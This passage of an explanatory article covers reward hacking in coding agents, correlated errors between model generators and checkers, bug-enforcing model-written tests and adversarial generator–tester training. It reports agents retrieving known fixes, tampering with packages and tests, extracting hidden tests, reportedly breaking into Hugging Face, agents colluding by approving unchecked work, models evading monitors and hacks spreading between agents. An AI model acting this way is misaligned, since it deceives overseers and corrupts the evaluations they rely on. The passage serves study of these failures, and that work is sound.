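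Blocking access to existing fixes is difficult in practice. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that after the company cleaned the local history, its agent looked for fixes on GitHub. Poolside could not simply block GitHub, because other parts of the evaluation needed it. Dan and colleagues instead let the agent contact only the model while it works. Some agents that could not fetch a fix then altered the stored packages that the program depends on, a change that doesn't appear in the submitted patch. To stop such changes from counting, Dan and colleagues apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project and grade it there. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and attacked several other victims, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

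### How should a score treat runs that cheated?

METR's work in 2026 shows the same problem on longer tasks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, developed with METR, in which an agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code and match the original's output exactly. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of the benchmark in most of its attempts, using various elaborate methods to get the grading material out of the testing software. That rate doesn't show how many of these efforts succeeded.

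The released version gives agents no internet access and keeps some tests hidden, so a program that only looked up stored outputs would fail. But most of the 25 programs are open source, and a model may have memorised their code during training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did seem to have memorised. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

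METR (2026) ran into a further difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also cheated often. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR was trying to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs that cheated:

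| Runs that cheated count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts runs in which the agent cheated as failures, which probably understates what the model can do, because agents also cheat on tasks they could solve. In the SWE-bench Pro comparisons, when agents had to work alone, they still passed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the tasks they had passed by retrieving the answer, though the share may be lower on much longer tasks. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

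METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

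## Can language models catch the errors of language models?

Ludwig and colleagues used a panel of three language models to judge whether agents had taken shortcuts, and the panel missed many that human readers found. Developers rely on models similarly when they ask one to review code or write tests for it. How many errors a model catches depends on its accuracy and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

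### Shared mistakes

Suppose a generator gets 10% of cases wrong, and a checker also misjudges 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, they coincide in 10% of 10%, or 1% of all cases. If they share every error, they coincide in the full 10%, and the checker catches nothing. Between these extremes, the overlap depends on the correlation ρ between their errors. When both have the same error rate p, the share of cases where both err is

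p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

| Correlation (ρ) | Both err | Generator's errors missed | False alarms, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0% |

The checker is 90% accurate in every row, so its overall accuracy cannot be used to measure how much its mistakes overlap with the generator's. A checker that shares the generator's mistakes also raises fewer false alarms, so developers may prefer it.

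Engineers faced the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two universities wrote the versions without discussing the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

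The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. For example, the programmers had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they could do by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may remove individual slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. They caution that they studied a single application, and that extra versions may still help, though less than the theory predicts.

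N-version programming was expensive, so it mostly interested people who build safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap. However, those versions may not be independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Picking wrong options at random would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Switching to another company's model may therefore help less as models improve. Using one model's answers to grade the others inflated the scores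 of models less accurate than the grading model, because their wrong answers counted as right wherever the grading model had made the same mistake.

A vote among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

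These results are only a rough guide to code review. Some wrong answers attract almost everyone, so random choice is too low a baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a fairer baseline, based on how often other models agree on the same wrong answer to each question. Code can also be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, although Churilov's five models all invented the same 104 package names. A reviewing model may also recognise a mistake it would have made itself. GPT-4o, for example, found the flaw in its own redirect code once Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers mentioned the type of attack.

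### How a test can protect a bug

A model that writes tests can share the generator's mistake for a simpler reason, which is that it reads the mistake in the code. Suppose a shop ships orders of €50 or more free, and a generator writes this function:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    else:
        return 5
```

An order of exactly €50 should ship free, but the function charges €5. A developer asks a model to write tests for the function. The model derives the expected fee from the condition `total > 50`. Since 50 is not greater than 50, its test asserts that the fee is 5, which matches the code's behaviour but not the shop's requirement.

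Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests into four kinds by running them on both the faulty code and a corrected version. The shipping function can illustrate all four:

| Test | Faulty code | Corrected code | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order of €50 costs €5 to ship | passes | fails | Fault-enforcing |
| An order of €50 ships free | fails | passes | Fault-revealing |
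| An order of €80 ships free | passes | passes | Weak |
| An order of €20 ships free | fails | fails | Invalid |

Many test generators keep only the tests that pass on the current code. Here, such a tool would keep the tests asserting that a €50 order costs €5 to ship and an €80 order ships free, and discard the one that found the bug. The two remaining tests run every line of the function, so the suite has full line coverage. If somebody later fixes the bug by changing `>` to `>=`, the remaining €50 test will fail, and the fix will look like a new bug.

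Discarding failing tests can be reasonable. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (2024) explains that Meta's tool, TestGen-LLM, discards them because it cannot determine whether a failing test has found a bug or merely contains a wrong assertion. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about 40–50% of the tests models wrote from a plain prompt were usable. If the code is already correct, the passing tests also serve as regression tests, warning developers when existing behaviour changes.

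Two studies from 2024 tested language models on buggy code. In *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) ran generators such as CoverUp on buggy code written by people. The tools produced tests that confirmed the bugs and rejected tests that revealed them. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed models a Java test and asked whether its assertion was correct. Given the whole class and its documentation, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of correct assertions when the code was correct, but only 47% when the researchers had put a bug in the code. A later revision adds GPT-5-mini, which did better in both cases but whose rate fell further, from 92% to 65%. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern.

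### Keeping the code out of sight

One remedy is to have the model write tests without seeing the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) evaluates this with five models and faulty programs that models had written. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after the faulty code, in the same conversation, and about 25% when it saw only the task description. Both kinds of suite ran more than 95% of the code's lines on average, so coverage can't explain the difference.

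Giving the model both the description and the code led to hardly better tests than giving it the code alone, which suggests that the model relied mostly on the code when it had both. Tests written from the code remained worse than tests written from the description even when the model was asked to summarise the code, reason step by step or verify its own tests. Deliberately vague descriptions still led to better tests than the code did.

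Hiding the code barely lowers the detection rate, but 25% is still low. The study made detection harder than usual by excluding faults that more than half of the reference tests caught and choosing the least detectable remaining fault for each task. It also used mostly small models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found a similar limit for model-written code. Even when models had a specification and inputs that triggered the faults, their test suites detected at most about 30% of them.

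Most tools that use a language model to generate oracles show it the code under test. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reports that 15 of 20 such methods use the program under test, and only 6 use a specification.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured the consequences in three large Python projects. They put small artificial faults into 145 past pull requests (proposed sets of changes) and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code.

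| Kind of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

An ordinary tool would keep the fault-enforcing and weak tests, because both pass. Depending on the project, between 11% and 29% of the tests it kept would assert the faulty behaviour. It would discard all 626 fault-revealing tests, along with 4,763 invalid ones. A developer who read every discarded test would find that roughly one in nine revealed a real fault.

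In one SciPy example, the artificial fault reversed a check, so calling a function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test asserts that the default call should raise an error. A developer would probably notice that this was odd if they read the test, but not if they only saw that it passed.

The percentages apply only to code that contains such a fault. A test can't enforce a fault in correct code, so the share of fault-enforcing tests in a real suite should be lower. Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests, and 83–91% were still enforcing their fault at the end. However, they put the same fault back into each later version of the code, so the result shows that these tests rarely stop working by themselves but doesn't measure how long a real bug would survive before someone noticed it.

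### Tests that are meant to fail

Meta has since built a system that looks for failing tests instead of discarding them. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe how it examines a proposed change:

- A model reads the change with its title and summary, infers what the change is for, and lists ways it could go wrong.
- The system creates broken versions of the old code that contain these mistakes.
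- It generates tests that pass on the old code and fail on the broken versions.
- It runs the tests on the new code. A failure means that the change has altered some existing behaviour.

Suppose the old version of the shipping function used `>=`, and a developer accidentally changed it to `>` while updating the fee. A test that expects a €50 order to ship free would pass on the old version and fail on the new one. The system still can't determine which version the shop wants, so somebody has to ask the developer.

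This method produced at least one such failing test for 7.9% of the changes it examined, about twice the rate of a simpler version that did not infer the purpose of the change. Rule-based and model-based filters then removed most of the likely false alarms. Over about six weeks, Meta reported 41 failures to engineers. Eight came from real bugs, four of which would have caused serious problems in production. The engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so a success rate of one in five was tolerable. Meta ran the system only on changes it considered high-risk, and the rate might be lower elsewhere. The method also needs an old version that behaves correctly, so it can't find a mistake in a new feature.

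### Models as reviewers

A model can also read a proposed change and comment on it, as a human colleague would. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures how often such reviewers find a known defect in a pull request, and the best systems found about a third of the defects. If 10% of changes are defective, and a reviewer catches a third of those and never flags a correct change, its approval lowers the chance that a change is defective only from 10% to about 7%.

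The benchmark also measures the share of a reviewer's comments that are useful, which can differ widely from the share of known defects it finds. Of the comments made by Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78.0% were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Developers who use such a tool see the useful comments but not the missed defects, so they may trust it more than they should. Every model tested improved on both scores when prompted to reconsider its own comments.

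The benchmark may understate how well models can review code, because two of the three systems tested could not run code or use tools. A coding agent that can try out a change might find more defects. The results may also be too favourable, because Claude Opus 4.5 selected the defects it classified as detectable, which may have excluded some that a human reviewer would catch. The figures also don't show how well models review code written by similar models, where shared mistakes could lower recall.

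Other benchmarks showed similar weaknesses. *SWR-Bench* (2025) reports a best overall F1 score of 19%, a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Of 100 false alarms the researchers read from a reviewer based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, many came from misunderstanding the surrounding code, and 13 came from a lack of knowledge about the project or its field. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) follows reviews through several rounds of discussion and revision. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did better than most models, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2 raised few concerns and missed many defects. Most models also missed more defects in TypeScript and C# than in other languages.

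Making a model reviewer stricter may cause it to reject good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often flagged correct programs as violating their requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. The models' explanations could be persuasive without giving the real basis for the verdict, so developers can't reliably identify false alarms by reading them.

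The way a change is presented can also affect a model's review. Comments and good names help a model infer what code is supposed to do, but a model that relies on them may accept code that does something else, such as the `encrypt` function that only encoded its input. In the 2024 study by Konstantinou and colleagues, replacing meaningful names in the tests with labels like `test0` and `var1` lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

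Using several reviewers helps only if they miss different defects. Three independent reviewers that each catch a third of the defects would together catch about 70%, but if they all catch the same third, the second and third add nothing. Models are better at spotting code that looks strange. A table of stored answers is much easier to recognise than a comparison that should have included 50, and GPT-5 missed none of the known cases of gaming in EvilGenie.

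### Bugs that a run can confirm

The best evidence for language models as checkers comes from searches for bugs in existing software. According to *AnyPoC* (2026), model-based tools from companies and universities have found hundreds of bugs and security vulnerabilities in real-world systems. These bugs had survived whatever checks the developers used before release, so models can notice errors that other checks miss.

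Such discoveries don't require the model to be right most of the time. *AnyPoC* reports that these tools often have high false-alarm rates, and that people can't check the claims as fast as models produce them. It has agents write a proof of concept, a small test that triggers the suspected bug. If the test crashes the program or breaks a security rule, the bug is real whatever mistakes the model made. The shared errors that ruin a vote therefore do less harm here, because running the program confirms the bug. The test itself still needs checking, because an agent might produce something that looks like a successful attack without triggering a bug in the program. *AnyPoC* lists this kind of reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

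A search for bugs also has an easier goal than a review. It succeeds if any of its many attempts finds a bug, and nobody counts the bugs it misses. A reviewer has to decide whether one change is correct, and developers will treat a lack of comments as approval. Hundreds of confirmed vulnerabilities show that models can find serious errors, but not what share of the errors they found. A model could be excellent at such searches and still have low recall as a reviewer.

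Logic errors are harder because running the program may not confirm them. The faulty shipping function doesn't crash when it charges €5 for a €50 order, and an attacker gains nothing from it. Becker and colleagues also separate crashes from failures that can be recognised only by knowing what the developers intended, which they may never have written down.

An independent check can catch some logic errors. A database can return the wrong rows without an error message, but testers can detect this by asking for the same information in two ways. For example, the number of products priced above €10, plus the number priced at €10 or less, plus the number with no price should equal the total number of products. If it doesn't, testers know the database has a bug, even without knowing the correct numbers.

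Models can help find such relationships. *Agentic Evolution of SQL Test Generators* (2026) describes Argus, a tool that looks for pairs of database queries that should give the same result. A separate solver verifies that they are equivalent, and a model supplies pieces of code that turn each pair into many concrete tests. Neither step relies on the model to judge whether the database's output is correct. The paper notes that agents sometimes mistake intended behaviour for bugs when they have to make that judgement themselves.

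The success in finding vulnerabilities should therefore carry over to logic errors where a program has an older version, a second implementation or a known mathematical property to check it against. Much everyday code has none of these, or has only properties too weak to reveal the error. A tester could check that a larger order never costs more to ship than a smaller one, but the faulty and corrected shipping functions both satisfy this rule. A checker needs the shop's policy, or someone who knows it, to determine whether a €50 order should ship free.

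## What happens when a generator and a checker are trained against each other?

Models can write far more tests than people can, so some developers train one model to write code while training a second, the tester, to check it by writing tests. Ideally, better tests would expose subtler bugs, and better code would force the tester to write more thorough tests. Whether this happens depends on how the tester is rewarded.

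### What each side gains

Suppose that, for the shop with free shipping from €50, half of a generator's programs are correct and the other half have the earlier bug, which charges €5 shipping on an order of exactly €50. The tester writes one test, and the training software runs it on a program picked at random. The last three columns show the test's average reward under three possible rules, each of which gives either 1 or 0.

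| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | Pay if the code passes | Pay if the code fails | Pay if a trusted solution passes and the code fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €80 ships free | passes | passes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| €50 ships free | passes | fails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| €20 ships free | fails | fails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| €50 costs €5 | fails | passes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the tester is rewarded when code passes, it does best with the easy €80 test, which finds nothing. If it is rewarded when code fails, it does best with the €20 test, which is wrong and fails every correct program. It does best with the test that finds the bug only under the last rule.

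The generator is rewarded for passing tests, so it scores best when the tests are easy. If the tester is also rewarded when the code passes, easy tests raise both rewards, and neither reward depends on whether the code meets the specification. Rewarding the tester for failures instead sets the two against each other, but the tester can then earn rewards by writing wrong tests that reject correct code.

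Paying for tests that separate programs doesn't solve the problem either. Both €50 tests split the programs in half, but the results alone don't show which half is correct. Identifying the correct half requires something outside both models, such as a trusted solution, human-written tests or a formal specification.

This outside reference takes a lot of work to supply, because every training problem needs its own. It can also be wrong, as some of HumanEval's original solutions were, or impose details that the specification leaves open.

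These conclusions are based only on which behaviour the rewards favour, and a model may not learn that behaviour. In the Countdown-Code experiments, for example, most models never discovered a loophole that would have increased their reward through reinforcement learning alone.

### Prover–verifier games

In an earlier experiment with opposed models, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions to grade-school math problems were correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover earned them when the verifier accepted its wrong ones. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also found that training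 only for correct answers can make solutions harder to follow.

The verifier learned from problems with known answers, so neither side could change what counted as correct. Kirchner and colleagues left it to future work to study training with few or no known answers. Their result may not apply to code, because a program has to be right for every input, while a grade-school problem has one answer.

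### Opposed models with a trusted solution

UTRL, a 2025 system, applies a similar method to code. According to *RM-RF* (2026), one model learns to write tests that catch another model's bugs, and the other learns to pass them. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) reports that UTRL still depends on reference programs during training. *ATGen* (2025) makes the tester's task progressively harder by searching for faulty programs that pass the tester's current test but fail a trusted suite.

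Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, let the tester read the generator's code, so that it can aim at particular weaknesses. The system also stores earlier tests that the generator failed. The two rewards are

generator = ½ × (old + new)

tester = α × valid + (1 − α) × ½ × (old − new + 1)

where "old" and "new" are the generator's pass rates on stored and new tests, "valid" is the share of new tests that are correct and usable, and α sets the balance between validity and difficulty. Suppose α is 0.5 and the generator passes 80% of the old tests. Valid tests that it always passes earn the tester 0.70, and valid tests that it passes half the time earn 0.825. If only half of those harder tests are valid, the reward falls to 0.575.

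To determine validity, the software runs each test on a trusted solution. If the tester predicted the wrong output, the software substitutes the right one before testing the generator's code. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes this way and compared them with two alternatives. These are average scores on three coding benchmarks:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained on human-written tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
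|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 did better than human-written tests, but never by more than about a point. Letting the tester see the code seems to have helped, since the smallest model's score fell from 57.0% to 55.0% when the researchers hid the code.

Changing α produced many of the effects the payoff table predicts. When α was 1, the tester was rewarded only for validity and settled on trivial tests, so the generator's rewards rose without a matching improvement. Rewarding only difficulty, by setting α to 0, made training unstable and cut the tester's score for test quality by almost half. The trusted solution still corrected wrong expected answers before they reached the generator.

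Without that correction, correct programs would have failed most of the largest trained tester's tests. On a separate benchmark, only 36.8% of that tester's tests were right, up from 27.7% before training.

Checking tests against a trusted solution can block wrong tests without encouraging useful ones. In *MAS-OPD* (2026), 80% of the tester's score depends on whether a trusted solution produces the outputs the tester predicted, and the other 20% on whether the test is well formed. A correct but unhelpful test, such as the €80 shipping test, would therefore get full marks.

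### When the two sides collude

Here, a generator and a checker "collude" when both earn more reward without doing better work. They need not communicate or intend to collude. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a checker can hide a generator's weaknesses by becoming more favourable to it.

Wang and colleagues argue that a single model writing both code and tests would collude with itself if it could see the code while writing tests, because easy passes would make up for the penalty for weak testing. Their comparison does not examine this, since its single model wrote tests without seeing the code. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains its test-writing and repair agents separately, partly because jointly trained agents might adapt to each other instead of to the specification.

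*V₁* (2026) describes two specific forms of collapse when one model learns to write programs and judge them. The model gives each program a score v between 0 and 1, and trusted tests supply the true value y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for a judgement is

1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and otherwise 0

Without the 0.2 limit, the model learned to score everything near 0.5, which avoids large errors but gives no information about the program. This collapse must depend on how training responds to risk or uncertainty, because average reward alone gives the model no reason to prefer 0.5. When a program has an even chance of being correct, the average reward for a score of 0.5 is no higher than for 0 or 1. At any other odds, whichever of 0 or 1 is more likely to be right gets a higher average reward.

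In the other collapse, the generator submits empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to judge. Suppose a model earns 0.3 on average for its code, by solving 30% of its problems, and 0.6 for its judgements. If it submits nothing and rejects every submission, it earns 0 for code and 1 for judgements, which raises its total from 0.9 to 1. *V₁* prevents this by training the judge only on pairs that include at least one correct program. The paper describes both collapses but does not report how often they occur.

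Weak tests do less damage when the generator's reward doesn't depend on them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicted that rewarding any test that all correct programs pass would lead to trivial tests. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, tried this reward and compared it with their own. Theirs is based on how much a test result reveals about a program's quality, as judged by trusted tests, and is given only if better programs tend to pass. The two €50 shipping tests are equally informative, but the one that requires a €5 fee gets no reward because the faulty programs are more likely to pass it.

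A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.9% on five benchmarks with this rule, 33.9% with the simpler reward and 33.5% without training as a tester. The simpler reward lost most of the benefit of training a tester but did not make the code worse, because the generator's reward always came from the trusted tests. Nunez and Najafirad leave a version without trusted tests to future work, and name coordinated errors between the two roles as one obstacle.

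Agents can also start to approve each other's work without any training. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had to reject each other's work unless they had seen a complete record of it. The record was too long to send, so the agents were always required to reject. But after each verdict, they learned only whether the work had been correct. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting it earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The work was correct 87% of the time, so breaking the rule earns an average of 8.7 points, compared with 1.3 for following it.

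Over ten rounds, both agents accepted unchecked work in 65.0% of rounds. Luo and colleagues then trained the model with rewards based on whether it had the evidence rather than whether its guess was right, and the rate fell to 1.0%. In this game, the incentive to stop checking was stronger when the agents were better at their tasks.

### Can the models manage without a trusted solution?

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, trained a model in both roles without any known answers. For each problem, their software runs several generated programs against several generated tests and selects a group of programs whose results agree. The generator earns 1 for each program in the group. The tester earns

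A + λM + F

where A is 1 if a program picked from the group passes the test, and M is the share of deliberately altered copies of that program that fail it. F is −1 if the test can't run and 0 otherwise, and λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training. M is there because a trivial test would earn the full reward for agreement without it.

Training the generator and tester together raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on the coding benchmarks from 34.7% to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on how the software chose the group. Training only the generator, with tests from a tester that did not learn, lowered the score to 31.1% or 32.9%.

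As printed, though, the formula has a loophole, because a test that fails every program gets the maximum score for M. With λ at 1.5, such a test scores 1.5, while a correct test that catches a fifth of the altered programs scores only 1.3. On LiveCodeBench, three of the four ways of choosing the group lowered the share of correct tests from 84.4% to between 68.4% and 75.2%, while the fourth raised it to 91.3%. The loophole may have contributed to the drops, unless the software counts M only for tests that the original program passes.

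Fan and colleagues also found that the choice of group could become less reliable as training went on, which they call *selector drift*. When they rechecked the selected programs with official tests, the share that failed fluctuated and sometimes rose. They then adjusted the selection rule before every step, using just ten problems with known solutions and tests. This kept the error lower and raised the coding score to 42.2%. The same method without M in the reward scored 35.3%, hardly better than the untrained model.

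Ten problems take much less work to prepare than a reference for every task, but they can only calibrate the selection rule. They can't reveal a mistake that every program makes on some other problem. If all the candidates charge €5 for a €50 order, the correct test fails them all and appears to be wrong. For this reason, *CoSPlay* (2026), a method for improving code and tests together without training, avoids deleting tests that no program passes.

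Using the true answers to reward only one side can make training worse. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a proposer role suggests small programs and a solver role predicts their output. Without a filter on the proposed problems, training collapsed irreversibly, whatever the reward. The collapse came sooner when the proposer's reward used the true answers but the solver's did not.

### When the test is wrong and the code is right

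A wrong test can also spoil a correct program after training. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models programming problems whose tests included some incorrect ones. The models could revise their code but not the tests, and after each attempt they saw one test that their program had failed.

In one example, the first program passed the two correct visible tests and all 16 hidden tests, but failed two incorrect tests from the checker. The model received one of these failures as feedback and changed the program to pass that test. The new version passed it but failed most of the hidden tests.

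Both open and proprietary models abandoned correct programs this way. Some hard-coded the wrong answer, while others broke a condition stated in the problem. Agents in ImpossibleBench had explicit instructions to stop if a test contradicted the specification. Here, the feedback looked like ordinary debugging help, so following it could reflect misplaced trust rather than an attempt to game the test.

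Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by adding examples with incorrect tests to the training data, but did not eliminate it. A model that learns from such examples to distrust failing tests may also ignore one that fails because of a real bug.

### Does updating the checker help?

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a generator improves, so developers have to keep improving the checker too. The paper studies four kinds of reward:

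| Source of the reward | Task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Changes to existing projects | Agents retrieved known fixes, interfered with tests or fitted code to visible ones |
| A model judging against a checklist | Web pages | Models wrote longer code to raise their scores |
| Users' reactions | Everyday programming | Reactions are mostly neutral and need interpretation |
| An agent inspecting the program | Long projects | The specification leaves many details open |

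For the first kind, the team added a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour during training. At intervals, a reviewing agent read recent runs, looked for new shortcuts and added recurring ones to the monitor's list. These are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, with the totals calculated from the other rows:

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
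| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model passed fewer tasks in total but many more without a flagged shortcut.

However, the figures may overstate how well the monitor worked, because it was also used to classify passes as clean. A shortcut that it missed during training would count as an honest pass in the results. Wong, Engels and Nanda found that models can learn to evade a monitor, so an independent review of the "clean" runs would be stronger evidence. The experiment also compares an updated monitor only with no monitor, so it does not show how much the updates added to a fixed list.

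When models were trained to write web pages, a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots rewarded increasingly long code. Training instead with a judge that operates the page in a browser and scores what happens produced better results on test tasks and kept the code's length stable. Using the second judge to select training examples also raised a model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

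The checklist judge ranked eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with them on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. Training rewards individual outputs, so a judge that ranks models well enough for a leaderboard can still give poor rewards.

The evidence is thinner for the other two kinds, user reactions and the inspecting agent. Among users' later messages, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team trained on these reactions directly because it expected a generator to learn to exploit a fixed model of what users like. The training improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The inspecting agent selected better training data than random choice did. Neither result shows a reward failing as the generator improved, so the general claim rests mainly on the tests and the web-page judge.

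### How hacks pass between agents

Coding agents often work from code that other agents wrote, so hacks can also spread from one agent to another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first produced two source agents that had learned to hack. They trained the underlying models on documents about the test environment, then with reinforcement learning against a checker that could be fooled. One source agent mainly changed how the test software reported results, and the other mainly ended the tests early.

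Other agents then received passing programs from a source as examples while they worked on different tasks. The researchers counted a hack only if the program contained a known exploit, passed the weak checker and failed a stricter one. These are the rates for some of the 14 models tested, with ten examples each:

| Receiving model | Examples mainly altering test reports | Examples mainly ending tests early |
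|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The receiving models picked up the hack by imitation alone, since their weights did not change. Hu and colleagues suggest that the first kind spread more easily because it looks like ordinary test support code. Most of the smaller open models hardly ever copied either kind, perhaps because they couldn't recognise or implement it. GPT-5.5 is a capable model but also had a low rate, so capable models don't always copy hacks.

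The researchers also built chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing programs. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On hard tasks, hacks often persisted after their original source had left, and in some chains they became more common.

A simple calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose each agent sees k examples, adopts a hack with probability a if one of them contains it, and otherwise solves the task honestly with probability u. While hacks are rare, each step multiplies their share among passing programs by about

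k × a / u

With five examples and a 10% chance of adoption, the factor is 0.6 if agents solve 80% of tasks honestly, and the hack dies out. If they solve only 20%, the factor is 2.5 and the hack spreads. The formula assumes these probabilities stay fixed, but in one set of chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the justifications written into the code also became more frequent and more persuasive.

These experiments deliberately began with agents that hacked and a checker that accepted their work, so the percentages don't estimate how often hacks spread in ordinary projects. Having an agent review its own or another agent's code before submission reduced the number of hacks that got through, but agents reviewing another agent's code sometimes rejected genuine solutions as well.

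## Does human review catch what the tools miss?

A developer who knows that the shop ships €50 orders free can see that the shipping function is wrong, even if it has passed its tests. Reviewers can also object to code that behaves correctly but will cause trouble later. But they need time to read the code, and they often depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

### What maintainers reject

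Suppose an agent repairs the shipping function like this:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total == 50:
        return 0
    elif total > 50:
        return 0
    else:
        return 5
```

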